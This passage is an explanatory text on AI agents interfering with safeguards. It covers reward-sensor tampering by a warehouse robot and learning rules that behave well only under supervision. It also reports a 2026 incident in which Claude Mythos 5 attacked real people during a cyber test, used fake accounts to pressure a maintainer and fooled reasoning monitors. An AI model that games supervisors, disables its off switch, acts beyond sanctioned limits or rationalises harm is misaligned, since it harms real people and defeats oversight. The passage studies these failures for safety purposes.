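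Without any such selection, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs, with the agent cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The agent tended to repeat its last action, so it mostly received the reward of −0.5 for repeated defection or 0 for repeated cooperation. This made cooperation look about as good as defection, even for an agent that considers only immediate reward.

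The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. In both tests it reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary learners, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with small populations.

Suppose the operator has ten warehouses and moves each robot to the next one every day. A robot that opens a gate by disturbing a sensor will spend ten of the following 100 days in that warehouse, enough for 200 crossings, so disturbing the sensor is still worth the 50. It stops being worth it only with more than 40 warehouses. If all the robots share one policy and train on the fleet's total reward, moving them doesn't help, because the policy collects the reward wherever the robots are.

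Context swapping also worked poorly in a simulated news service, where readers became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Population-based training made the recommendations more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests faster. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) explain in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that swapping weakens the incentive to change readers' interests but doesn't remove it, because a learner eventually returns to each environment. When they repeated the experiment, swapping slowed the change in interests at first but led to more change by the end.

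### Learning rules that ignore a block

An external block gives the robot another possible target, since it could learn to get around the block itself. Whether it does depends on its learning rule, as Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove. They add one element to the Markov decision process, the probability

P(executed action | policy, state)

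which lets the executed action differ from the one the policy chose. On the ramp, the policy may choose to cross while the block sends the robot the long way.

Most of the learning rules they compare estimate an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. They differ in which next action they count:

- Q-learning counts the best next action, even if the block would stop it.
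- Virtual Sarsa counts the action the policy chooses next, again as if there were no block.
- Empirical Sarsa counts the action that the robot actually executes next, so it takes future blocks into account.
- Evolution strategies don't estimate such values. They try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, so anything that gets around a block can survive.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values that would be correct without the block if the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. Virtual Sarsa does the same if its policy also settles on the actions with the highest estimated values. Neither rule gives the agent an incentive to defeat the block. Empirical Sarsa may not converge, but if it does, it can favour situations where the block doesn't apply.

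In the main experiment, an agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and got the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Doing the task honestly earned a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 more in either place. Before any real task, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor stopped the real task, with a penalty of 3. All 100 training runs of each method ended with the same behaviour. The average rewards below follow from these rules.

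| Learning rule | Usual choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor stops it | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor stops it | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent would average 1.8, and the evolved agents beat that by behaving well only where the supervisor looked. A robot that learned this way could cross carefully in all 299 supervised trials and speed up once the gate was fully open. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best choices here, despite their low rewards, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

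Ignoring modifications has a drawback. In a second environment, an agent could disable its own off switch, and in a third it could drink whisky that made its later actions mostly random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two methods did the opposite.

A strict ban also violates the theorem's condition, because the robot never crosses while the gate is shut. Suppose the robot observes whether the gate is open, and its estimate for crossing with the gate shut starts at 0. That estimate stays at 0 while the estimate for crossing with the gate open rises. Q-learning then assigns a higher value to an open gate than to a shut one, so the robot has an incentive to disturb the sensor after all. The operator can avoid this by hiding the gate's status from the learner, so that a single estimate covers both cases.

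The learner must also record the executed action. If it records "ramp" when the block sent the robot the long way, the learner treats the block as part of the environment and learns to account for it. But a learner that ignores the block may keep choosing the ramp, so if the gate opens by mistake, the robot crosses at once.

### Removing the reason to interfere

Farquhar and colleagues change what the agent maximises. They call part of the environment delicate if designers can't easily write a reward for it and deliberately influencing it can do harm. The grip sensor and the gate are both delicate in this sense. The incentive to interfere runs along a causal path from the robot's action through the sensor and the gate to the reward.

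A path-specific objective leaves that path out by scoring each action by the reward that would follow if the delicate part behaved as it would have under some default action. If the default is to leave the sensor alone, disturbing it scores −50, because the calculation assumes the gate stays shut. If a crew really resurfaces the ramp and the gate opens, the robot can still start crossing.

In one of their examples, a person blocks a short path beside a river. The agent can take a longer path for a reward of 1, or push the person into the river and take the short path for a reward of 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person, but an agent with a path-specific objective scores its options as if the person stayed put, so it takes the long path. When the researchers made one action in ten random, however, this agent sometimes pushed the person by accident and then deliberately took the short path.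 The method removes the agent's reason to cause a false alarm, but it doesn't prevent the harm that follows an accidental one. A robot that knocked the sensor by accident would still use the open gate.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in the simulated news service, treating readers' interests as delicate. It slowed the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and interests drifted even with random recommendations. Removing an incentive is enough only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that side effects of ordinary behaviour are unlikely to do harm, which is not true of a sensor that picks up dust whenever the robot passes.

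The designer also has to list everything delicate. If the list covers the sensor but not the maintenance log, the robot still has an incentive to alter the log. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't show what would have happened under the default action, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. For the ramp, a second sensor out of the robot's reach could show what the first would have read without interference, but an operator who has such a sensor could connect the gate to it instead.

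### Agents that decide for themselves what is real

An agent may not need to alter the evidence of a change if it also interprets that evidence. Language-model agents, which plan and act through software tools, sometimes have to judge from text whether they are in a test. If an agent is allowed to attack a simulated network but not a real one, its own judgement of which it faces determines whether it can go ahead with its task.

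In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on retrieving protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

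AISI published its analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October 2026. Its researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When asked, the model also agreed that attacking would be harmful, and then attacked. Its faulty justifications always treated real targets as simulated, whereas random errors would have gone both ways.

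Anthropic's replays suggest that timing matters. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning about harm to real people, placed in the model's notes before the attack, cut the share of replays in which it attacked from 83% to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that the developers were real raised that to 5%. Anthropic found that the model's progress notes made its approach look already validated. The difference from AISI's result may come from how the edits were worded or where they were placed.

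In September, Anthropic had assessed four other incidents, in which a misconfiguration gave internet access to models that had been told they had none. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from one incident, one at a time and without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to read the outputs as signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. Making the signs clearer barely changed the model's actions, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. In several places, the model wrote in its reasoning that the next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.

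A judgement like this gives a gate almost no useful evidence. Suppose a robot reports a new surface on 95% of resurfaced ramps and on 90% of worn ones. Its report multiplies the odds of a new surface by only 1.06, so a probability of 1% stays at about 1%. In the earlier example, the human inspector's pass raised it to 33%. Adding a second program to check the robot's reasoning may not help either. Anthropic found that monitors reading Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed its incident, because the reasoning led them to judge that the environment was simulated.

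In Anthropic's simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Only improved training would give reason to expect the same restraint outside a test.

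AISI's findings come only from cybersecurity tests, and the institute warns that written reasoning can't fully show what drove a model's actions. But the model's verdict is unreliable whether it was mistaken or rationalising, so a gate needs evidence from outside the agent. Until it has that evidence, the safer default is to treat the target as real. Isolating the test network is safer still, because an agent that misjudges its target then can't affect anyone outside the test. Anthropic believes the four earlier incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.
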